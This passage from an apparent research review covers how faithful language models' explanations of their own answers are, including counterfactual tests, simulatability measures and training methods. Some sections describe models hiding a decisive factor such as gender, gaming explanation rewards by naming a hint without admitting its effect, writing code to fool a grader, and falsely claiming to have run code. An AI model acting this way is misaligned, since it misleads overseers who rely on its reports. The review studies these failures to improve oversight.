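A model can also generate the test case itself. In an example from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have made it predict a low risk, and it answers that a pressure of 110 would have. Anyone can check this answer by changing the pressure to 110 and asking for a new prediction in a fresh conversation. Researchers call the changed case a self-generated counterfactual.

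A useful change has to be small as well as effective. A pressure of 80 might also produce "low risk", but it would reveal much less about the model's threshold. To find the smallest change that would work, Mayne and colleagues used simple tables with two to four features, such as age and education for predicting income, and ran each model on every possible combination of values, up to 1,936 per table.

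They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the proposed changes nearly always worked but were far too large. Asked what would raise its prediction for a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the biggest house the table allowed in 46% of cases. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little:

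| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer as claimed (income table) | 97.14% | 36.30% |
| Was exactly the smallest effective change (all tables) | 2.89% | 14.9% |

The researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed changes failed under every wording, which suggests that unstable answers were not the main cause of the failures.

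More capable models were no better at this, whereas in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, larger models changed their own answers much more reliably. The tasks probably account for some of the difference. The later study used film reviews and e-SNLI. A model can use general knowledge of reviews to work out that replacing "terrible" with "great" would change any competent review classifier's answer, but general knowledge doesn't reveal the exact income or blood pressure at which one particular model changes its answer.

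The later study also found that explanations can look better while becoming less accurate. When the researchers told models to identify the key reason for an answer before editing the text, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but they changed the answer less often.

### Does the explanation contain enough?

Insertions and hints can only expose influences that a researcher thought to plant. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, start from the explanation instead, and ask whether it contains enough information to account for the answer. Their method, called SCSuff, has four steps:

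1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The same model receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers those inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one.

If the answers vary widely, the explanation left out something that matters. The "beliefs" in the paper's title are the model's assumptions about what other inputs are possible, as shown by the inputs it writes.

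Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another if the model's answers can differ between inputs that share that explanation. For example, suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can, but answers "no" for penguins. The explanation is sufficient if the only other birds tested are sparrows and robins, but not if the test includes penguins. Judging the explanation by inputs the model itself generates is meant to be a favourable test.

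Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all. This need not conflict with the improvement that Siegel and colleagues found, because a larger model may be better at mentioning a word that mattered without being better at giving a complete reason.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) makes a related comparison with a simpler kind of explanation, in which models name their top three factors from a fixed list. The researchers measured how necessary each factor was and how often keeping only that factor preserved the answer. The models' rankings agreed only partly with these measurements, and their top three were often not the three strongest factors.

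### Consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanations are faithful, because they compare the model's outputs with its other outputs. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by unrelated internal processes and still be consistent. They regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they say this limit applies to their own measure, CC-SHAP, too.

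They also ran eight existing tests on 11 models, and the results differed widely. On e-SNLI, LLaMA 2-7b passed the insertion test 65% of the time and the hint test 1% of the time. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed the hint test every time because it ignored the hints. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the insertion test examined explanations written after the answer and the hint test examined reasoning written before it. Still, the disagreement means that no single score can represent a model's faithfulness.

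*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposes consistency checks because the model's true reasoning is inaccessible. That is a good practical reason to use them, but it doesn't answer the objection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead judges explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which suits readers who mainly want to know what the model will do.

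A stronger reply is that editing an input is an experiment on the model. If adding "blue" changes the answer while everything else about the input and the run stays the same, then "blue" affected the answer, whatever happened inside the network. An explanation that presents the deciding factors but omits "blue" leaves out a cause. The objection is therefore right about claims concerning how a model reasons, but too strong for claims about which parts of the input affected its answer.

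Researchers can also check the tests themselves by using explanations they know to be false. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits a model's stored facts to produce one version in which Berlin is the capital of France and another in which London is. Both versions should answer "no" to the same question, but for different reasons, so each version's explanation is unfaithful to the other. A good test should match each explanation to the version it came from. This method provides a known cause for the answer, which ordinary tests lack, but only for simple facts and only if the edit worked as intended.

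### What a pass and a fail establish

An explanation that fails an insertion or hint test, with the run otherwise unchanged, has left out something that affected the answer. The factors it mentions may have affected the answer too. In the suit example, T5 may have responded to "tall" as well as "blue". A failed counterfactual is more specific, because it shows that a particular prediction the model made about itself is false. A contradiction shows less, because the fault could lie in the explanations or in how the model reached its answers.

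Passing a test shows only that the test found no error with the changes it tried. This is weak evidence if the changes did not affect the model's answers, as the hints did not affect GPT-2's. It is stronger evidence if many varied changes affected the answers and the explanations mentioned those changes but not the ones that had no effect.

Even then, the explanation could be wrong about the steps between the input and the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 describes carrying, but the tracing found none. The explanation could still pass a test of which inputs mattered, because changing a digit changes both the answer and the figures in the explanation.

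## How much does an explanation help an observer predict the model?

Researchers can test an explanation without access to the model's internals by measuring how much reading it improves an observer's predictions of the model's answers. They call the accuracy of such predictions simulatability. The observer can be a person, but is more often another language model, because the experiments need thousands of predictions.

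Simulatability measures only one kind of usefulness, since a reader can learn about the subject from an explanation that doesn't help her predict the model. It also differs from what Phi-CCT measures, because an explanation can mention the factors that mattered and still not help a reader predict what the model will do next.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

The simplest measure is the share of the model's answers that an observer predicts correctly after reading its explanations. Hase and colleagues saw two problems with this measure. The observer may be able to predict the answer from the input alone, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped. The explanation may also give the answer away, which they call leakage. For example, one of their models was asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It answered "exhaustion"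 and gave the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which reveals the answer even to an observer who hasn't read the question.

Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score deals with the first problem by subtraction. For each input x, with the model's answer ŷ and explanation e, they compute

d = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

where each term is 1 if the observer predicts ŷ from the information after the bar, and 0 if not. So d is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. To deal with leakage, they also show the observer each explanation without its input. If the observer can still predict the answer, the explanation counts as leaking. The score gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, whatever their sizes:

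LAS = ½ × (average d for leaking explanations + average d for the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 0.30, while the other 10 lower it by 0.10. The raw gain is (90 × 0.30 − 10 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.26. The LAS score is (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.10.

The lower figure shows that the explanations do badly when they don't reveal the answer, but half of it depends on only ten explanations. This is a practical problem because about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak the answer, as do nearly all of those in e-SNLI. The adjustment also only reduces the effect of leakage, because the other half of the score still comes from leaking explanations, where an observer may improve just by reading off the answer.

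Hase and colleagues used the score to compare the four designs they had built from T5. The observer was another T5 network, which they had trained to predict each model's answers. These are the scores in percentage points, with human explanations of human answers for comparison:

| Explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| One for each possible answer, used to choose the answer | 6.7 | 10.3 |
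| Written from the input alone, used to choose the answer | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Written for the chosen answer, as an extra output | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Written from the input alone, as an extra output | −15.8 | −7.1 |

On both datasets, explanations helped more when the network wrote them for a particular answer. That makes sense, because an explanation written without regard to the answer can support a different one. Explanations from the best design help about as much as those written by people, and their lead on e-SNLI is well within the margin of error.

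The scores also depend on the observer. When the researchers used RoBERTa instead of T5 as the observer, the score for human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1. When three of the researchers acted as the observer on 600 items, their item-by-item scores correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29).

### A game that rewards being predictable

If simulatability is the goal, one can train for it directly. Hase and colleagues set up a game between two networks. One answers and explains, and the other tries to predict its answer from the input and the explanation. The first network keeps its usual training on labels and human explanations, but its loss gains a new term:

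−α log p(ŷ | x, e) + (1 − α) log p(ŷ | e)

The first part of the loss falls when the explanation helps an observer who also has the input predict the answer. The second part rises when the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, so it penalizes leakage. The researchers set α to 0.8 or 0.9, which gave most of the weight to the first part. The loss trained the network to adjust its explanations, but not to choose more predictable answers.

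The results were modest. In the more stable of two versions, the share of leaking explanations fell from about 86% to 75% for one design on CoS-E. But only one of the four changes in LAS scores was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1 on e-SNLI, and those explanations still misled the observer more often than they helped.

Even a clear success would not have shown that the explanations were true of the first network or clear to a person, because the game rewards any wording that helps this particular observer. Hase and colleagues had already found that people were better at predicting people's answers and networks were better at predicting networks' answers, and they warn that training two networks together may widen that gap.

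### Predicting answers to other questions

Leakage is a problem mainly because the observer predicts an answer that the explanation was written to support. Chen and colleagues avoided this by having the observer predict the model's answers on other inputs, such as a question about penguins when the explanation was about eagles. They called this counterfactual simulatability and split it into two measures.

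Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's answers, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Suppose the other questions ask whether sparrows, robins, penguins and bats can fly. The explanation "All birds can fly" implies "yes" for the first three and nothing for bats. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and robins but "no" for penguins, precision is 2/3.

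Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions an explanation covers. An explanation about what humans eat covers more varied questions than one about what Muslims eat, so it scores higher. Chen and colleagues found that more general explanations were neither more nor less precise.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten further questions, and people judged which answer the explanation implied. Precision, the share of these judgments that matched the model's actual answers, averaged about 80%, when guessing would get about half. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. To check the method, the researchers also made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

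The correlation between precision and people's ratings of plausibility was only 0.012. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because two raters' scores correlated at 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the model more predictable. Hase and colleagues similarly found that the strongest predictor of a crowd worker's rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

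Precision doesn't show how well the observer would have done without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) made that comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with 28 volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers. Reading the explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be chance with about 700 predictions in each condition. One volunteer correctly predicted an answer about police officers, then changed the prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

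Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. On questions that both answered, the language model and the person made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. Results from language models may therefore overstate how much explanations would help people.

### Counting the errors that an explanation removes

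*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a third measure, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which compares the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30. This means the observer makes 30% fewer errors with the explanation than without it. Dividing by the possible gain keeps NSG from understating how much an explanation helps when the observer was already accurate without it.

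One reason for a new measure is that strong models have become harder to test with planted hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in a plain-language summary of their work that Anthropic stopped using the hint test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its models had begun to ignore the hints.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explained its answers. Five other language models, acting as observers, then predicted the first model's answer for a similar profile from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The test used 7,000 such pairs, including 1,000 about whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot spare everyone.

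NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and observers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models weren't consistently better. A model's short explanation for the user helped observers more than its full reasoning trace, which was about five times as long.

These gains can be reconciled with the earlier finding that models misjudge the smallest change that would alter their answers. To predict a model's answer, an observer often needs to know only that blood pressure mattered more than age, not the exact blood pressure at which the prediction flips.

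The gains may not carry over to other kinds of task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, with models up to Claude Opus 4.8 as observers. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the observers' predictions. After the Qwen models received extra training in explaining, their explanations helped weak observers but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

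### Explanations that mislead every observer

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still badly mislead observers in some cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, with the highest rates for the smallest models. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

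In one case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models spared the women each time, but neither explanation mentioned gender. An observer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice in the swapped case.

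The name "highly misleading" is somewhat too strong for the whole category. The definition doesn't require that the observers would have been right without the explanation, so they might have got some of these cases wrong anyway. Other cases may be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once and models sometimes change their answers between runs. Repeated runs of two models suggested that this inconsistency accounts for only a minority of the errors.

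A model's stated confidence is a partial guide to which of its explanations to distrust. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised observers' accuracy by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence, 8.9 at medium and 2.9 at low. The other proprietary models showed much the same pattern, but the smaller open models did not. Oddly, confidence did not indicate whether the answer was correct. Across all models, high-confidence answers were right 57% of the time and medium-confidence answers 58%.

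### Does a model know something about itself?

An explanation could help an observer without drawing on any special knowledge of the model, because any sensible argument for the same answer might be enough. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer.

In all five families, a model's own explanations helped observers predict it better than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short tenure, while Sonnet's focused on her low salary and junior post for someone of her age and education. In a second profile, the employee had a longer tenure and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she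 would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly when they read its own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

The average advantage was small, however:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with outside models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
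| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on a model reporting on itself. The other model's explanations could still be true, since two models may weigh a patient's symptoms in the same way.

The remaining tenth has several possible causes. A model that reasons before answering can use its own reasoning trace, but this can't explain the advantage of the Gemma models, which don't write one. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model might observe its own reasoning, or might have learned facts about its own habits during training. In the second case, the model could predict its behavior without insight into the causes, just as a person who knows she is usually late can predict her arrival without knowing why.

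Other evidence on self-knowledge is just as divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise found that models learned to explain their own internal workings better than other models could, including more capable ones.

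But similarity might explain these results. Explainers tend to do better the more they resemble their target, and a model resembles itself more than any other model does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model has special access to the concepts it has learned, but that better self-prediction doesn't show that it is aware of its own processing.

Some results count more directly against self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at judging other models'. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests it examined, a simple classifier given only a numerical representation of the prompt did as well as the model itself. A model could therefore pass such tests using only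 the prompt, without any information about its own state.

### From helping prediction to being faithful

Even if every faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model, it doesn't follow that every explanation which helps is faithful.

Suppose a model has separately memorised the answer "yes" to "Can it fly?" for every kind of bird, including penguins. Its explanation for eagles is that they can fly because all birds can. Without this explanation, an observer would probably expect the model to answer "no" for penguins. With it, the observer treats the model as if it followed the rule and correctly predicts "yes". The explanation improves the observer's prediction even though it is false about both birds and how the model reached its answers.

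An explanation can also help without being a true report by correcting an error the observer tends to make. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the three smaller observers, when given no explanations, wrongly expected the answer to change in 30% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations cut that error rate by about half. A long list of reasons may do this by making the original answer seem secure, whether or not the model used those reasons. The two stronger observers made the mistake less often, and their accuracy rose by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

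An explanation can also help by giving the observer information about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), by Hong and Roth, models answered questions about a passage that did not always contain the answer. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. In its earlier reasoning, the model had noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The same remark would help an observer predict how any careful reader would respond. A Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

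A true explanation can just as easily fail to help an observer predict the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no person could use them to predict anything. A short explanation can have the same problem. If a model has memorised that 5! is 120, a truthful report of this doesn't help an observer predict its answer for 6!.

Sometimes the observer lacks a fact that the model used. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so the prediction may be wrong even if the explanation is entirely accurate.

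An explanation that truthfully says a choice was random also gets no credit under NSG. In one driving scenario, GPT-5.2 chose between outcomes with equal numbers of deaths and wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily". If that was true, no observer could reliably predict its next choice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* acknowledges this limitation and suggests running the model repeatedly to see whether its choices vary.

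### Which inputs to ask about

The choice of counterfactual inputs decides a good part of the result, and each method makes it differently.

Chen and colleagues had language models write questions based on the explanation. These questions test whether the model's answers are consistent with the stated reason, but they are a poor way to find a reason the explanation left out. If an explanation of a loan decision mentions only income, the questions will tend to be about income, even if the model also relied on the applicant's postcode.

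*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes the second profile from the data regardless of what the explanation mentions, so the comparison can reveal a factor the explanation left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. It changed its prediction for a divorced black woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once, so the pair doesn't show which one mattered.

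In tests on one model, NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed the two profiles to differ in more features. NSG also varied with the subject, averaging 42.8% across all 18 models for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. One Gemma model scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted its answers better without its explanations. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending only on how the researchers had produced the follow-up questions.

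Chen and colleagues conclude that the people who use or develop a model should choose the inputs they care about. For example, a lender who wants to know whether a model responds to race needs pairs of applicants who differ only in race. A high average over changes in salary, tenure and education would not show whether the model responds to race.

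## Can training make explanations more accurate?

A corpus like e-SNLI can't teach models to report their own reasons, because it gives every model the same explanation to imitate for each example. As Cheah, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's. Researchers therefore have to experiment on each model to determine which explanations are accurate for it.

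The explanations used as training targets can also become outdated during training. Suppose a model follows a hint and answers B, so a true explanation would mention the hint. Training the model to write this explanation changes the same weights that produce its answers. If the model then stops following the hint, the target explanation no longer describes how it answers.

### Naming the word that mattered

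Doi and colleagues began with one-word explanations. They used two versions of the language model Tulu-2, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and three tasks: classifying tweets as positive or negative, natural language inference, and sorting news headlines by topic.

For each word w in an input x, they blanked out the word and measured how far the model's probability for its original answer ŷ fell:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

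This is a simple form of feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a share of the credit for the output. In "I hate waking up early", "hate" might get the highest score. The researchers trained the model to do one of three things with the top word: name it, return the sentence with it blanked out, or replace it so that the answer would change ("I love waking up early").

To test an explanation, the researchers edited the input as it suggested and gave the edited input to the model in a new session. The explanation passed if the model's answer changed. On tweets, training raised the larger model's pass rate from 14.0% to 25.5% for explanations that named words, from 11.0% to 20.4% for those that blanked them out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for those that replaced them. Pass rates rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. Training on the correct task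 labels instead gave little or no improvement.

These pass rates understate how many explanations were true. On tweets, even the training targets that named or blanked out a word passed only about a third of the time, probably because many inputs contain several words that support the answer. For example, "I hate this awful rain" would still be negative without "hate".

Some of the improvement carried over to new settings. On tweets, a model trained only to name words also got better at blanking them out and replacing them. Although it had trained only on tweets, its pass rate for naming words rose by 7.2 percentage points on natural language inference and 4.4 on news. Gains in the other two styles carried over poorly to new tasks. When the researchers allowed explanations of more than one word, only the naming style improved consistently regardless of the number.

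In explanations that passed, the model trained on tweets often named words like "hate" and "love" for tweets, but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. The researchers take this as a sign that it hadn't just learned a fixed trick. But the model could have picked these words from general knowledge of the task. The study didn't test whether each model named its own influential words better than it named another model's.

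### Rewarding the right mentions

Cheah and colleagues trained models to write whole sentences, using reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Was this (A) to be helpful or (B) to take credit? A training step works like this:

1. The model answers A.
2. The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model now answers B, so the word changed its answer.
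3. The model receives the edited question with the answer B and writes 16 explanations.
4. A program gives each explanation one point if it mentions "secretly" and none if it doesn't. If the model had still answered A, the program would have given the point for leaving the word out.
5. The training algorithm makes explanations that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

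If four of the 16 explanations mention "secretly", the average score is 0.25. Those four score 0.75 above the average, and the other twelve score 0.25 below it. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from the step. The researchers carry out the first two steps before training begins, and they balance the data so that half of the edits change the answer. A model that mentions every edit, or none, therefore gets only half the points.

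They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, either on inserted words or on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table shows Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an edit changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions the edit. The new datasets test common sense and questions that take several steps to answer.

| Model and type of edit | Before | After | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
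|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, inserted words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, inserted words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The gains for hints carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen, but the gains for inserted words mostly didn't. One possible reason is that the hints always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model's answer matches the hint, the hint probably changed the answer. So "mention the hint when it matches the answer" is a good rule on any dataset, but there is no such simple rule for an inserted word like "secretly".

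Transfer between the two kinds of edit was weak. Training on hints raised Llama's score for inserted words from 0.048 to 0.178, while training on inserted words raised its score for hints only from 0.038 to 0.057. (These figures follow the paper's results table. Its discussion section lists 0.178 for the opposite direction.) Qwen gained almost nothing in either direction.

The researchers also tried ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to say yes or no when asked whether an edit changed its answer. For hints, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from about −0.05 to 0.59. But when models trained this way were asked to explain their answers, they gave generic explanations that left out what had influenced the answers. So a model can have the information it needs for a true explanation and still not use it when writing one.

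### When the answer key goes out of date

Cheah and colleagues made their key from the original model and did not update it. They warn that some of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the key, but they didn't measure this drift.

They suggest redoing the experiments at every training step. That would keep the answer key current, but if training could also affect the answers, a model could earn every point by ignoring all edits and mentioning none. Its explanations would be accurate in this respect, but it would be worse at the task, because the word "secretly" should affect what we think of Jordan.

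A fixed key may be good enough if the model's behaviour stays close to the original. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to say how their answers would change without a certain part of the prompt, such as a hint. They took the correct replies from the original model and added a penalty for departing from its behaviour:

L = L(explanation) + λ × (distance from the original behaviour)

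The behaviour still shifted a little. When the old and new behaviour implied different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour better 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. This is surprising because every training example described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

The researchers then altered the network's internal state at many points. Changes that affected the answer tended to affect the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the answer and explanation share some computation, at least for hints.

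### CHIVE: learning from unexpected behaviour

Hints and single words are only a small part of what influences a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for more varied causes with an automated system called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
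2. Another model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code actually returns 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 answers but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

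The researchers use the measurements as ground truth, because the agent's written explanation may be incomplete or partly wrong. They turn the measurements into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour. They count a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15.

Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were trained on about 37,000 and 40,000 of these claims, respectively. Each model saw one of its own answers and had to say whether a given edit would change it. Both got better at this on new investigations, including some built from a different source of prompts. They also improved on hints, which were not in the training data.

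One of the hint tests used posts about moral disputes, to which a user had added an opinion. Before training, the smaller model always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model predicted too few changes. Even after training, it predicted only 11% of the changes that occurred, though it never predicted one that did not occur.

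These gains probably don't come from models observing themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well on the new investigations just by reading the transcript. A Llama model trained on the data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B itself did after the same training.

Training on the agent's written explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. In the moral disputes, the smaller model learned to blame the user's opinion whether or not that was true, doing so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't.

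CHIVE can also test tools that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers asked Opus 4.8 to judge claims about Gemma with and without three such tools. They measured AUROC, the chance that it rated a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5. Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each tool.

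One of the tools translates activations into sentences. When an edit changed the behaviour, the tool explicitly named the edited feature as the cause only 0.6% of the time. It also misled Opus once, when Gemma was asked about streamers' goals and looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function, but the tool's output was about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter.

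In a plain-language summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers note that most of these behaviours are simpler than the ones safety teams use the tools to investigate, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. They still value the tools, but only as suggestive evidence about causes.

### Describing internal computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses the results of experiments inside the network as training targets. In one task, researchers replace part of the model's internal state and train a model to predict how the output will change. In another, the trained model predicts the effect of removing a hint. The table shows how often the predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

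| Task | Qwen, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing part of the internal state | 5.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% |
| Removing a hint | 8.9% | 58.1% | 83.4% |

In a third task, the model describes what kind of text activates a certain feature, meaning a direction in the network's internal numbers. If the feature activates on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The researchers insert the feature's numbers into the prompt as if they were a word, so the model doesn't have to find the feature in its own processing.

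Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, while a Llama with 70 billion weights scored 63.9 on the same features. The larger model's score rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a translation between the two networks' internal numbers. Much of the smaller model's advantage on this task therefore came from already using the same format as the features.

The hint results seem to conflict with CHIVE, which found no advantage for self-prediction with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear when the behaviours are more varied.

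A newer study does find an advantage on varied tasks. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about how the model behaves in its usual role as an assistant. It uses the same weights and can draw on the assistant's internal state, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant. Some of the training questions come from CHIVE's method.

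The researchers tested whether the observer could detect flattery, cheating and false claims by the assistant, such as saying it had run code. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly and 0.828 for a more capable model that read the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored 0.684 and 0.647.

The 0.907 comes from the probabilities the network gave each possible answer. When the observer reasoned in writing and then stated a probability, it scored 0.823. The researchers suspect the answer format accounts for most of the difference. They did not test whether the observer's free-form answers were accurate.

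### How models could game the training

Some training methods reward explanations for supporting the correct answer. MARIO, a 2023 method that Cheah and colleagues contrast with their own, rewards an explanation if it makes an outside judge more likely to predict the correct label. If a model chooses the right label because of a teacher's hint, a good argument for that label will earn a higher reward than saying that the hint determined the choice. Rewarding explanations that people find persuasive has the same problem. An unfaithful explanation can earn either reward even when the reward works as intended.

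Rewards based on a model's behaviour are better, but they have loopholes too. In one example from Cheah and colleagues, a hint attributed to a colleague changed Qwen's answer to C. After training, Qwen gave much the same explanation as before but added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This sentence earned the point for mentioning the hint, although it doesn't state that the hint changed the answer. The researchers also checked whether explanations copied more from the prompt after training, and found no significant increase. The explanations did become shorter, especially when they didn't mention the edit to the prompt, and shorter explanations carry less risk of a wrong mention.

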